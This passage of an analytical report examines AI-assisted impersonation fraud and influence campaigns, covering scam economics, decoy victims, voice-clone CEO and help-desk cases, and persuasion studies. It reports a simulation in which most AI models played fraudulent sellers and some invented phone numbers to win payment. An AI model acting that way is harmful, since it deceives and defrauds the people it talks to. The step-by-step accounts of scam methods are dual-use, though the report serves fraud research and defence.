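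The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, compared with a fee of $35 or $70. The buyers were software and knew they were in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how often real people would pay. It does show that most of the models would carry on these conversations.

Eight of the ten models took part in almost every conversation, and only xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all of them. The others differed in ways that refusal counts don't show. Meta's Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until delivery, which defeated the fraud.

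This behaviour raised the cost of success, but the cost remained low. Opus cost about 13 cents per payment, compared with less than half a cent for the four cheapest models, and even 13 cents is trivial next to a $35 fee. A refusal therefore hurts an attacker mainly by making him look for another model, and he has several to choose from, including some he can run on his own computers.

Only the buyer who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person often declined to pay. This buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model complied. Some sellers responded by inventing a name or telephone number. Two models gave a number in 24 conversations, and the buyer paid in all of them. The buyer could not call the number, and a call would not have been an independent check because the number came from the seller.

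Providers can also scan conversations for signs of fraud, but this works better for some frauds than for others. The researchers who ran the romance-baiting experiment tested three widely available filters on simulated dialogues. One flagged almost 98% of tax scams, in which the caller makes threats. None correctly flagged any of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, which consisted mostly of one person being kind to another.

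### Decoy victims

When conversation costs an attacker little, software decoys that pose as victims do him little harm if they only waste his time. An attacker who earns $1.9 million by pursuing everyone at $0.10 each would have to meet 19 million decoys to lose it all. If each decoy also cost him a $500 payment account, about 3,800 would be enough.

In the simulations by Satyam and colleagues, the scammer keeps reassessing whether he is talking to a victim or a decoy during each conversation. His average earnings turned negative when decoys made up 55% to 60% of his contacts. By then he was abandoning many conversations early, and the share he abandoned rose from under 1% when decoys were 5% of his contacts to 78% when they were 80%. Across most of this range he still took money from about half of the real victims he met, so decoys protected people mainly by leaving him fewer real victims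 to talk to and making the scam unprofitable.

Satyam and colleagues also simulated what happens when the scammer automates. They gave him 50 payment accounts, which he could not replace. The effect depended on what automation changed:

- **More contacts per day.** Contacting people eight times as fast only made him run out of accounts in about an eighth of the time.
- **Cheaper conversation.** When each turn cost an eighth as much, he stayed in conversations longer and his average profit from each rose by 37%. But decoys extracted his account details more often, so he ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying the two figures gives almost the same total profit as before.
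- **A larger population.** When the same number of decoys had to cover eight times as many people, he held 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 before running out, and his total profit was about seven times as high.

Automated follow-up thus helps a scammer most if it lets him reach people among whom decoys are rare. Defenders would have to add decoys as fast as he adds contacts. Satyam and colleagues treat these thresholds as properties of their model, not forecasts. A real scammer who can buy new accounts would last longer than the one in the model.

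A decoy has the same advantage as an impostor who approaches strangers, because the scammer has never met the person he thinks he is talking to. The decoy only needs to behave as victims generally do. In the simulations, making decoys more lifelike raised the share that obtained account details from 23% to 52%. The share fell to 2% when the scammer was made as good as possible at spotting ordinary decoys.

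Decoys also work outside simulations. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, which uses language models to attract real scammers and keep them talking for long periods so that researchers can study their tactics. Satyam and colleagues based parts of their model on another system, which had held more than 2,600 conversations with real scammers. About 32% of the conversations that developed far enough yielded payment details that investigators could pass on to banks.

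## Impersonation aimed at people who barely know the person

Fraudsters who impersonate a particular person often approach people who have little to compare the imitation with. In several well-known recent cases, they contacted help-desk staff who serve callers they have never met, employees who seldom deal with senior executives, a resident who got a voicemail supposedly from a local law officer, and business leaders and politicians who knew a government minister mainly by reputation. The imitations ranged from a video meeting full of fake colleagues to a phone caller who apparently made no effort to sound like anyone else.

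### Help desks

A help desk resets passwords for employees who are locked out of their accounts. Large companies often hire contractors to run their help desks, and the contractors' staff may answer calls from thousands of people without knowing any of them.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, hired the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk. In August 2023 a caller claimed to be a Clorox employee and asked for a password. Cognizant's staff provided one, and hackers used it to get into Clorox's network. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 for $380 million, plus punitive damages. Clorox argues that the caller simply asked for the password and used no "elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques," in a passage quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

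Insurance Journal (2025) describes the suit's partial transcripts of three calls. In one, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to provide it. According to Clorox, the staff reset passwords without asking for an employee number or the name of the caller's manager.

The caller seems to have done little more than claim to be the employee. He had no authority over the agent and didn't need any, since resetting passwords was the agent's job. A perfect voice clone would not have helped, because the agent had no memory of the employee's voice to compare it with.

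Clorox has a reason to make the deception sound crude, because that makes Cognizant look more negligent, and it chose which parts of the calls to quote. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. The two companies dispute who was responsible for security, but neither has suggested that a convincing voice played any part.

Clorox says it had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for checking callers' identities, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. In general, asking for a manager's name stops only callers who have not prepared, because an impostor can often find it on a networking site. Calling the employee back on the number in the company's records would be a much better check.

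The $380 million is what Clorox says it lost, not what the attackers gained. An attack can do enormous damage even if it earns the attackers little.

### Employees who hear from a distant superior

An employee may know a senior executive's face and voice from company meetings or videos without having spoken with them privately. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and concerned a confidential transaction. He suspected fraud until he joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office.

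Hong Kong police said that everyone else in the meeting was fake. The fraudsters had prepared the footage from public recordings, so the false colleagues could not hold a real conversation. They asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him instructions and ended the meeting. He recognised some of the people on the screen, but he knew them only well enough to recognise their faces and voices, and the format gave him no chance to test anything else.

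Unlike the Clorox caller, these impostors probably needed a good imitation, since the written message alone had made the employee suspicious. The number of fake colleagues may have mattered as much as the quality of each imitation, because each colleague seemed to vouch for the others.

In the largest recent case, which involved many companies, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in November 2026 accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of helping to steal about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. Police arrested the three men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The United States is still seeking their extradition, so no court has yet tested the allegations. The men allegedly used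 technology that the announcement calls "super intelligence" to copy voices and sometimes faces, which does not require a generally capable system.

The Associated Press describes the alleged method in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee, often in the accounting department, received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes his image, in a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major law firm and told the employee where to wire the money.

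Soall usually played the lawyer, and he had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that the group also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. The AI may have added little. An accountant at a hospital or a pet food company is unlikely to have met a particular partner at an international law firm, so Soall mainly had to sound like a British lawyer.

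It is less clear how well the victims knew their own chief executives. Greig describes them as lower-level employees, but the US Attorney spoke of deceiving "corporate executives", some of whom may have dealt with the chief executive regularly. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that the group looked for employees with authority to transfer large sums. In a large company, such an employee may hardly know the chief executive, but in a small one the two may work in adjacent rooms. The case therefore shows that the group chose people for their access to money, but not that it chose them because they barely knew the chief executive.

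The reported losses allow an estimate of how often the scheme worked. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) gives the losses of six companies, which average $5.3 million and range from $2.7 million, at a bank in Rhode Island, to $11.6 million, at a British financial technology company. At that average, about 24 companies would account for the $129 million total. This fits the "dozens" of victims mentioned in Edelson's Hebrew-language article on the case (2026).

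Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026. If it approached at least 2,000 and between 24 and 60 of them paid, its success rate was at most 3% and could have been well under 1%. Yet even if it approached 9,000 companies, it took in more than $14,000 per company approached. The group could therefore have worked for days on each company and still made a profit, not counting what it paid the people who laundered the money.

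The clones may have been more convincing than the low success rate suggests, because many targeted companies may have ignored the first email and so never heard a cloned voice.

Edelson reports that in October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message from the supposed chief executive about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement, and was told to contact the lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. The imitation had convinced the employee, but one person's belief was not enough to release the money.

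The nondisclosure agreement may have been as useful to the group as the cloned voice, because it gave the employee a seemingly legitimate reason not to mention the deal to a colleague who knew the chief executive better.

### Residents who hear from a law officer

In a common American fraud, a caller claims to be from the police or a court and tells the victim that there is a warrant for their arrest, often for missing jury duty. In October 2026 the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, reported a version that impersonated a real officer. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that fraudsters left a resident a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser and also used his photograph. Cole calls Moser the sheriff, but Moser is probably a captain, because the article also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff and links to a local television report about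 a captain's voice.

Cole does not mention any loss. It is also unclear whether the resident had ever heard Moser speak, but few people know the voice of a particular officer in their county. Someone who doesn't know it can judge only whether the caller sounds like a police officer, and any confident speaker might pass that test. The threat of arrest gives the resident a reason to act quickly, and the name and photograph belong to a real officer whom anyone can look up.

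The voice clone may be useful because people can look Moser up. A worried resident who searched for his name might find a video of him speaking and conclude that the voice matched. The search would feel like an independent check even though it relied entirely on resemblance. Calling the sheriff's office on its published number would not depend on how the original caller sounded.

A voicemail also removes most of the difficulty of holding a conversation, because the impostor can take time to prepare it and the listener can't interrupt with a question. The same recording can go to every household in the county, unlike a message that imitates somebody's brother.

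Cole also mentions recent jury duty and warrant frauds in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The reports from those states do not mention voice cloning, although some note that the callers' voices and tones resembled those of local officers. Ordinary acting might explain this, since people who have met few police officers may share a general idea of how officers talk.

Some fraudsters pose as officers without imitating any real one. The US Department of Justice (2026) has charged three people over a scheme whose members allegedly posed as federal agents and persuaded older people to convert their savings into gold or other currency and hand it over in person for safekeeping. The group received or tried to obtain more than $3 million from at least five victims. The victims apparently had no particular agent in mind, so the impostors didn't have to resemble anyone.

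### People who know a public figure by reputation

Senior politicians are useful to impersonate because business leaders and foreign officials will take their calls. In February 2025 impostors phoned some of Italy's richest business leaders, posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff. They asked for money to ransom Italian journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The story was timely because Iran had released an Italian journalist only weeks earlier.

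Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million after hearing what seemed to be Crosetto's voice. He later said it had all seemed real. The police traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it. The impostors also approached the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and other prominent business figures.

Many Italians could recognise Crosetto's voice from television, so the impostors needed a reasonable likeness. But a business leader who had only seen him in interviews would not know how he asked for favours on the telephone. The strange request may even have raised less suspicion than it would have coming from a friend, since most people have no idea how a minister would pay a secret ransom.

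Someone who knew Crosetto personally was harder to deceive. According to the minister, a businessman friend called to ask him why his office wanted the friend's mobile number, which Crosetto already had. The friend could tell that the request made no sense without hearing anything wrong with a voice, and he could reach Crosetto quickly.

In mid-June 2025, somebody impersonating the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, set up an account on the messaging service Signal with a display name that looked like his official email address. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The cable described the messages as AI-generated imitations of Rubio's voice and writing style,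 and warned that the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts.

American officials called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Some of the recipients may have met Rubio, his office could verify or deny a message within minutes, and a foreign minister has staff to arrange such conversations. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the imitation was too poor or the recipients were too well protected. The impostor lost little more than an account, which anyone can set up.

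Moratti might easily have lost his money for good, and other impostors have obtained much more. Cole reports that in February 2026 fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. That one fraud took almost as much as the entire alleged scheme against dozens of companies. The banker may have known the managing partner well, so we would need to know how often the two had spoken before counting this case as a deception of near-strangers.

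### How authority makes up for a weak imitation

Victims may comply with an official or a superior whether or not they recognise the person. An employee who gets a call from the chief executive will usually follow a reasonable instruction because of the caller's position, and would do the same for a chief executive appointed last week. Ruth's sister, by contrast, would send money because the caller is Ruth. An impostor who claims a position therefore has to show only that he holds it, while one who exploits a relationship has to seem like the person.

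Authority also makes the victim less likely to ask questions that would expose the impostor. A sister can ask what Ruth had for lunch, but a junior accountant would feel awkward quizzing the chief executive, and a resident threatened with arrest may be afraid to annoy the officer. Ashraf's argument that an imitation need only be plausible to someone under pressure fits these cases well, but the cases do not prove it, because nobody knows how the same victims would have reacted without pressure.

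Even if authority explains much of why these scams succeed, one reason fraudsters also use cloned voices is that a small improvement is valuable when each success brings in millions. Suppose a group approaches 2,000 companies and a clone raises its success rate by only half a percentage point. It gains ten more victims, who would together lose about $53 million at the average loss in the alleged executive scheme. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect such a small effect reliably.

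A clone can also remove a reason for refusing. The Arup employee was suspicious of a written message until a meeting convinced him or her. Companies have taught their staff for years to confirm suspicious emails by speaking to the sender, and an impostor who can imitate the sender's voice can exploit this advice. The advice still works if the employee makes the call, using a number that did not come from the message.

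Impersonating someone in authority has limits that better imitation would not remove. A chief executive's order does little for an impostor if the company requires a second person to approve the payment, or if its bank delays unusual transfers. The request also has to be one that the impersonated person has the authority to make. The impostor posing as Crosetto had to explain why a minister needed private money, and each such explanation gives the victim more to doubt, whereas a request to reset a password needs no explanation.

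### What the official figures can show

*AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the FBI logged over 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million. CaraComp, a company that sells facial recognition software, gives the exact number of complaints as 22,364 in *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026). The average loss was therefore about $40,000 per complaint.

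Investment scams accounted for more than $632 million, or about 71% of the losses. Some of these scams imitate a real person to strangers, using a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Others use AI only to write messages or invent a financial adviser. All other categories combined accounted for at most about $261 million, and the total does not show how much of either sum involved imitating a specific person.

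Impersonation as a whole costs far more. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from American consumers, recorded about $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams. That year the FBI recorded about $2.77 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, and $406 million in losses to people posing as government officials. Adding these figures could count some losses twice, because a victim can report the same fraud to both agencies. The figures also include losses to many impostors who claimed to represent a bank or an agency without copying any real individual.

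All these figures leave out victims who never complain. CaraComp notes that the FBI considers its figure for AI-related losses a likely undercount. People may be ashamed, see no chance of getting their money back, or not yet know they were deceived. Companies may also prefer to keep a loss quiet. If victims of some kinds of fraud are more willing to come forward than others, the figures misrepresent each kind's share of the total as well as the total itself.

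Whether victims mention AI in a complaint depends on what they noticed or assumed. They may mistake an excellent clone for a human mimic, or a human mimic for AI. Müller and Choong's listening game suggests how large these errors could be. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to telephone impostors, 100 of them after hearing a cloned voice, and they judge voices as the game's players did. They would identify 71 of the clones but also mistake 324 of the 900 human voices for AI. Nearly 40% of the victims would then report a clone, although only 10% had heard one, and 82% of those reports would be wrong. Real victims are not listening for fakes and may not mention their suspicions, so actual complaints could overstate the share of clones by less than this, or even understate it.

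Complaints also reveal very little about failed attempts. If 50 people report losing money to a false sheriff, the fraud may have deceived half of those who heard it or one in 10,000. In the executive scheme, unusually, prosecutors gave a rough idea of how many companies the group targeted. But it is still unclear how well the imitation worked, because the number of employees who spoke to a false chief executive and refused to pay is unknown.

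Even a complete and accurate count of successes and failures would not show how often the quality of the imitation decided the outcome. That depends on whether the same victim would have complied with a worse voice imitation, and the Clorox case suggests that some would have. The agencies would also need to record how well each victim knew the imitated person, to show whether a better imitation matters more to people who know that person.

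An experiment could answer this more directly. Companies already train staff with fake phishing emails, as the university did in Czybik and colleagues' study. With an executive's consent, a company could make training calls using the same script and randomly assign employees to hear either a clone of the executive's voice or an unrelated voice. The difference in compliance rates would measure the clone's effect. Comparing employees who work with the executive every day with those who have never met him would show how much familiarity changes that effect.

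## Influence campaigns aimed at strangers

Some impersonators want to change votes or opinions rather than steal money. They can easily find strangers to target, since hardly any voter has met a presidential candidate. But a few hundred changed minds seldom decide anything, so they usually have to succeed with more people than a fraudster, who can live well on a few hundred victims.

### What counts as success

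The fraudster in the earlier example reached a million people, took money from 300 of them and earned $580,000. Suppose a campaigner reaches a million voters in an election his opponent is about to win by 10,000 votes. If he persuades 300 of her supporters to stay at home, she still wins by 9,700 and he has gained nothing. To win, he needs just over 10,000 of them to stay at home, or just over 5,000 to switch sides.

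Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. They count two steps, because people have to receive a message and then accept it. An impostor's audience must also accept the imitation. If he tries to reach N of his opponent's supporters, a share r receive the message, a share p of those accept the imitation, and a share s of those stay at home as a result, he removes

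N·r·p·s

votes. With a million supporters, r and p at 60% and s at 1%, that is 3,600 votes. A flawless imitation would raise p to 100% and the total to 6,000, which is still too few. Choosing people who barely know the imitated person raises p in the same way, but it does nothing to get the message to them or to make them care about it.

If somebody with an audience, such as an editor or a politician, passes the message on, the campaigner needs only a few successes, as a fraudster does.

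### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, people received a recorded phone message in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. He later said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

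Most recipients would have known Biden's voice from television, so the clone had to be recognisable. The format was ordinary, since American politicians often send recorded messages before an election. The request was the weak point because a president seldom asks his own supporters not to vote, and a listener could notice that without knowing how Biden talks on the telephone.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

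Nobody has measured whether the calls reduced turnout. If they kept one recipient in 100 at home, they prevented between 50 and 250 votes in a primary in which about 124,000 people voted. Biden won by more than 50,000 votes as a write-in candidate. Turnout records are public in the United States, so a researcher with the list of numbers could compare people who received the call with similar people who did not. The comparison would be convincing only if Kramer had picked the numbers more or less at random.

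An older experiment suggests that the fake Biden call had a small effect. Shaw, Green and colleagues (2012), in *Do Robotic Calls From Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, studied recorded calls in which Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, endorsed a judge before a Republican primary. The calls had no clear effect on turnout or on the judge's share of the vote, even though the voice was really Perry's and listeners had no imitation to detect. However, Perry was asking people to support a candidate, while the fake Biden call misled them about how voting works.

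The robocall had a much larger effect on people who never received it. News organisations around the world covered it, and within weeks the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. Kramer boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of attention. The call got this coverage because people had discovered it was fake, so such publicity would not help a campaigner who needed voters to believe the call.

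### Cloned newsreaders

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites two cases in which propagandists cloned the voices of people who report the news. In 2023, cloned voices of newsreaders on *Tagesschau*, a German television news programme, delivered false reports about the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2025, far-right social media channels cloned the voice of the journalist Georgina Findlay.

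News reports suit voice cloning because the reporter is often off screen. A propagandist can play a cloned voice over general footage of a city or a battlefield, and viewers have no face or lips to examine. There are also plenty of clean recordings of the reporter's voice to work from.

Regular viewers, unlike the other audiences in this section, may have heard the imitated person for hundreds of hours through the same channel the propagandist uses. That familiarity probably protects them less than it would protect a friend, because a clone made from broadcasts reproduces the on-air manner they know. In a study by Gohsen and colleagues, volunteers were listening for clones but still misjudged about a third of the newsreaders' recordings.

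Viewers trust a newsreader largely because of the broadcaster, much as employees obey a chief executive because of the position. The broadcaster can therefore expose a fake report by denying that it aired it, but people who saw only a clip on social media may never hear the denial.

Both cases show that propagandists thought the method worth trying, but neither comes with a count of how many people believed the reports. View counts would not show this, because they would include people who scrolled past and people who shared the clip to mock it.

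### Invented journalists and borrowed professors

A campaign can also use a professional identity that looks credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two such campaigns. OpenAI had already banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them.

The first campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few views, likes or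 replies.

The false journalists did not have to resemble any real person. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described himself as an American freelance writer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), while Instagram's information placed his account in Iran. Editors regularly receive pitches from freelancers they have never met, and judge them mainly by the article. After the first article appeared, the next editor could look up the byline and find it. Some outlets hardly screened submissions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) mentions that one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication.

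The second campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, came from Russia and was mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. She hired researchers in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers wrote most of the centre's original material, so the operators needed little AI to produce it. The operators used ChatGPT to write forged leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings and, above all, reports to their superiors.

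An earlier Russian campaign borrowed the names of real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt, in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, adds that the list included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration governance, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

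The imitation was so poor that any colleague of the professor would have seen at once that she had not written the article. But a reader who had never heard of her saw a photograph, an academic name and an article that was competent because real migration researchers had written it.

OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to rate how far these campaigns spread. The scale runs from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for material that provokes a policy response or a similar concrete reaction.

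| Material | Identity used | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian social media comments | Accounts of supposed ordinary users | 2 |
| Burke Institute website and posts | Real academics, without their knowledge | Low 3 |
| Iranian articles | Seven invented journalists | 4 |
| Dark Clark | A government office, an invented research director, forged documents | 5 |

The campaign that used real people's names spread less than the two that relied mainly on invented ones. The campaigns also differed in many other ways, above all in how they reached an audience, so this doesn't show that real names are a handicap. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps such campaigns produce and translate more material but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. OpenAI's February 2026 report took a similar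 view of posts by Rybar, a Russian network. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the posts' impact depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on the AI-generated content.

### Whether an inattentive audience is enough

People scrolling through a feed rarely examine a voice or a byline, so they may not notice the flaws in an imitation. But they may also pay too little attention to be persuaded, so reaching millions of them may not make up for weak effects. In the formula above, inattention raises p and lowers s.

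*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how a foreign campaign affected ordinary users. The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 presidential election. Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once in 2016 and worked out which of the agency's posts had appeared in their feeds.

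Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the most exposed tended to be strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. Users also saw far more from national news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

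Heavy exposure was concentrated in a small group, which makes a large effect unlikely but also limits what the study could detect. One per cent of 1,500 people is 15, too few to estimate reliably what heavy exposure does. The study is good evidence that the Twitter posts did not influence large numbers of people, but weaker evidence that they influenced no one. It also leaves out Facebook and the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

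In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) controlled the exposure by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

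The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. On that measure, eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

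The researchers had chosen basic income, a subject that comes up in talk about jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

People who did see the message changed their views little. Adjusting for those who didn't see it doubles the estimated effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

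Timing explains part of the gap. Participants answered the questions right after the open conversation, whereas some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. But even among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

The chatbot evidently did not need concealment to be persuasive, since people in the open conversation could tell that it was trying to persuade them and changed their answers anyway. But they had also agreed to spend several minutes on the subject, which a campaign aimed at strangers cannot count on. With an effect of 21 percentage points, a campaign would have to hold such a conversation with about 48,000 people to change 10,000 minds. With an effect of 1 point, it would need a million regular users.

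Neither study tests the impersonation of a specific person. The Russian accounts posed as invented Americans, and the chatbot was presented as a chatbot. A trusted politician's voice might persuade people more than either, although the Texas experiment gives little reason to expect a short recording to have much effect.

Opinions may also be harder to shift than practical beliefs. A voter who hears that her polling station has moved can go to the wrong place without changing any of her opinions. The New Hampshire message was partly of this kind, so the small effects on opinion don't rule out a larger effect on turnout. Velez and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter in a close election.

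### A single person who passes it on

A campaign that cannot influence many people directly may still deceive someone who has an audience. In May 2026, according to their own reports, the Russian operators emailed schools in Lima from a fake address for the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles associate with massacres of Polish civilians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that, by the operators' account, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded.

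Everyone in this chain had an ordinary reason to go along. Schools follow instructions from the education authority, reporters cover events that have taken place, and politicians comment on the news. The operators had to deceive only the schools, which needed to recognise the education authority but not any individual there. If the operators' account is true, the supposed evidence was real photographs of real events by the time the story reached Poland.

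That account may be unreliable. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared but also found that the operators claimed credit for things they had nothing to do with. They were writing for superiors who presumably wanted to hear about successes.

OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that placed material in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports. The pattern is plausible, but the Breakout Scale ratings alone could not prove it, because news coverage itself can raise a campaign's rating. The sample also includes only operations that used ChatGPT and that OpenAI caught.

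An impostor can also get something newsworthy from the person he deceives. Biddle (2026), in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters*, reports that pranksters posing as a Ukrainian official got senior national security staff at OpenAI to say they wanted to expand their offensive military AI. This mattered whether or not the public believed the imitation, because the words came from the real OpenAI officials. A better-informed audience, which would help against a forged quotation, is therefore no protection against this kind of story.

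There is more evidence for the relay, in which others pass on a campaign's material, than for any other way a campaign might do harm without persuading a mass audience. Named outlets published work by the false journalists, and some of Dark Clark's forgeries spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. This evidence shows that the material reached people, but nobody has measured whether readers in Peru or Poland thought differently of Ukraine afterwards. A denial may have undone part of the damage or brought the story to people who would otherwise have missed it.

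The relay also makes it less necessary to imitate a particular person. A famous name attracts attention, but an editor can call that person to check the claim. An editor who would check a startling quotation from a minister may ask few questions of an unknown freelancer who submits a sensible article.

### Distrust of genuine recordings

Imitations could do harm even if nobody believed them, by making people doubt real recordings. Players in Müller and Choong's listening game had become worse at accepting genuine speech, which is consistent with this, but they were not asked about politics.

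A politician caught on tape could exploit such doubts by calling the recording a fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen a video.

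Experiments give the tactic some support, but mostly for a medium that people could always forge. They were done before voice cloning became common and cheap, and viewers may now be more willing to believe that a video is fake. No study has traced a loss of trust in genuine recordings to a particular impersonation campaign, and doing so would be hard because people hear about deepfakes from many sources.

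## When the attacker must get past a close associate

An attacker who can get what he wants from strangers has little reason to approach the imitated person's family or closest colleagues. But sometimes he can get it only by deceiving someone who has known the person for years. He can't choose an easier victim then, but he can still choose when and how to approach her.

### When no stranger will do

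Often only a close associate has the money, access or secret that the attacker wants. Ruth's savings may be in an account that only she and her husband can use, and her business partner may be the only other person who knows the lowest price they would accept for their firm. Associates also control who reaches powerful people. An impostor who poses as a minister's old friend may first have to convince a private secretary who has spoken to that friend many times. Some stories make sense only to a relative. A pension clerk, for example, would have no reason to pay Ruth's bail.

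An attacker who could target other people may still prefer a close associate if she is worth enough more to him. With the invented pass rates used earlier, she had to be worth more than twelve times as much as a near-stranger. A mother who thinks her child is in danger may well be worth that much.

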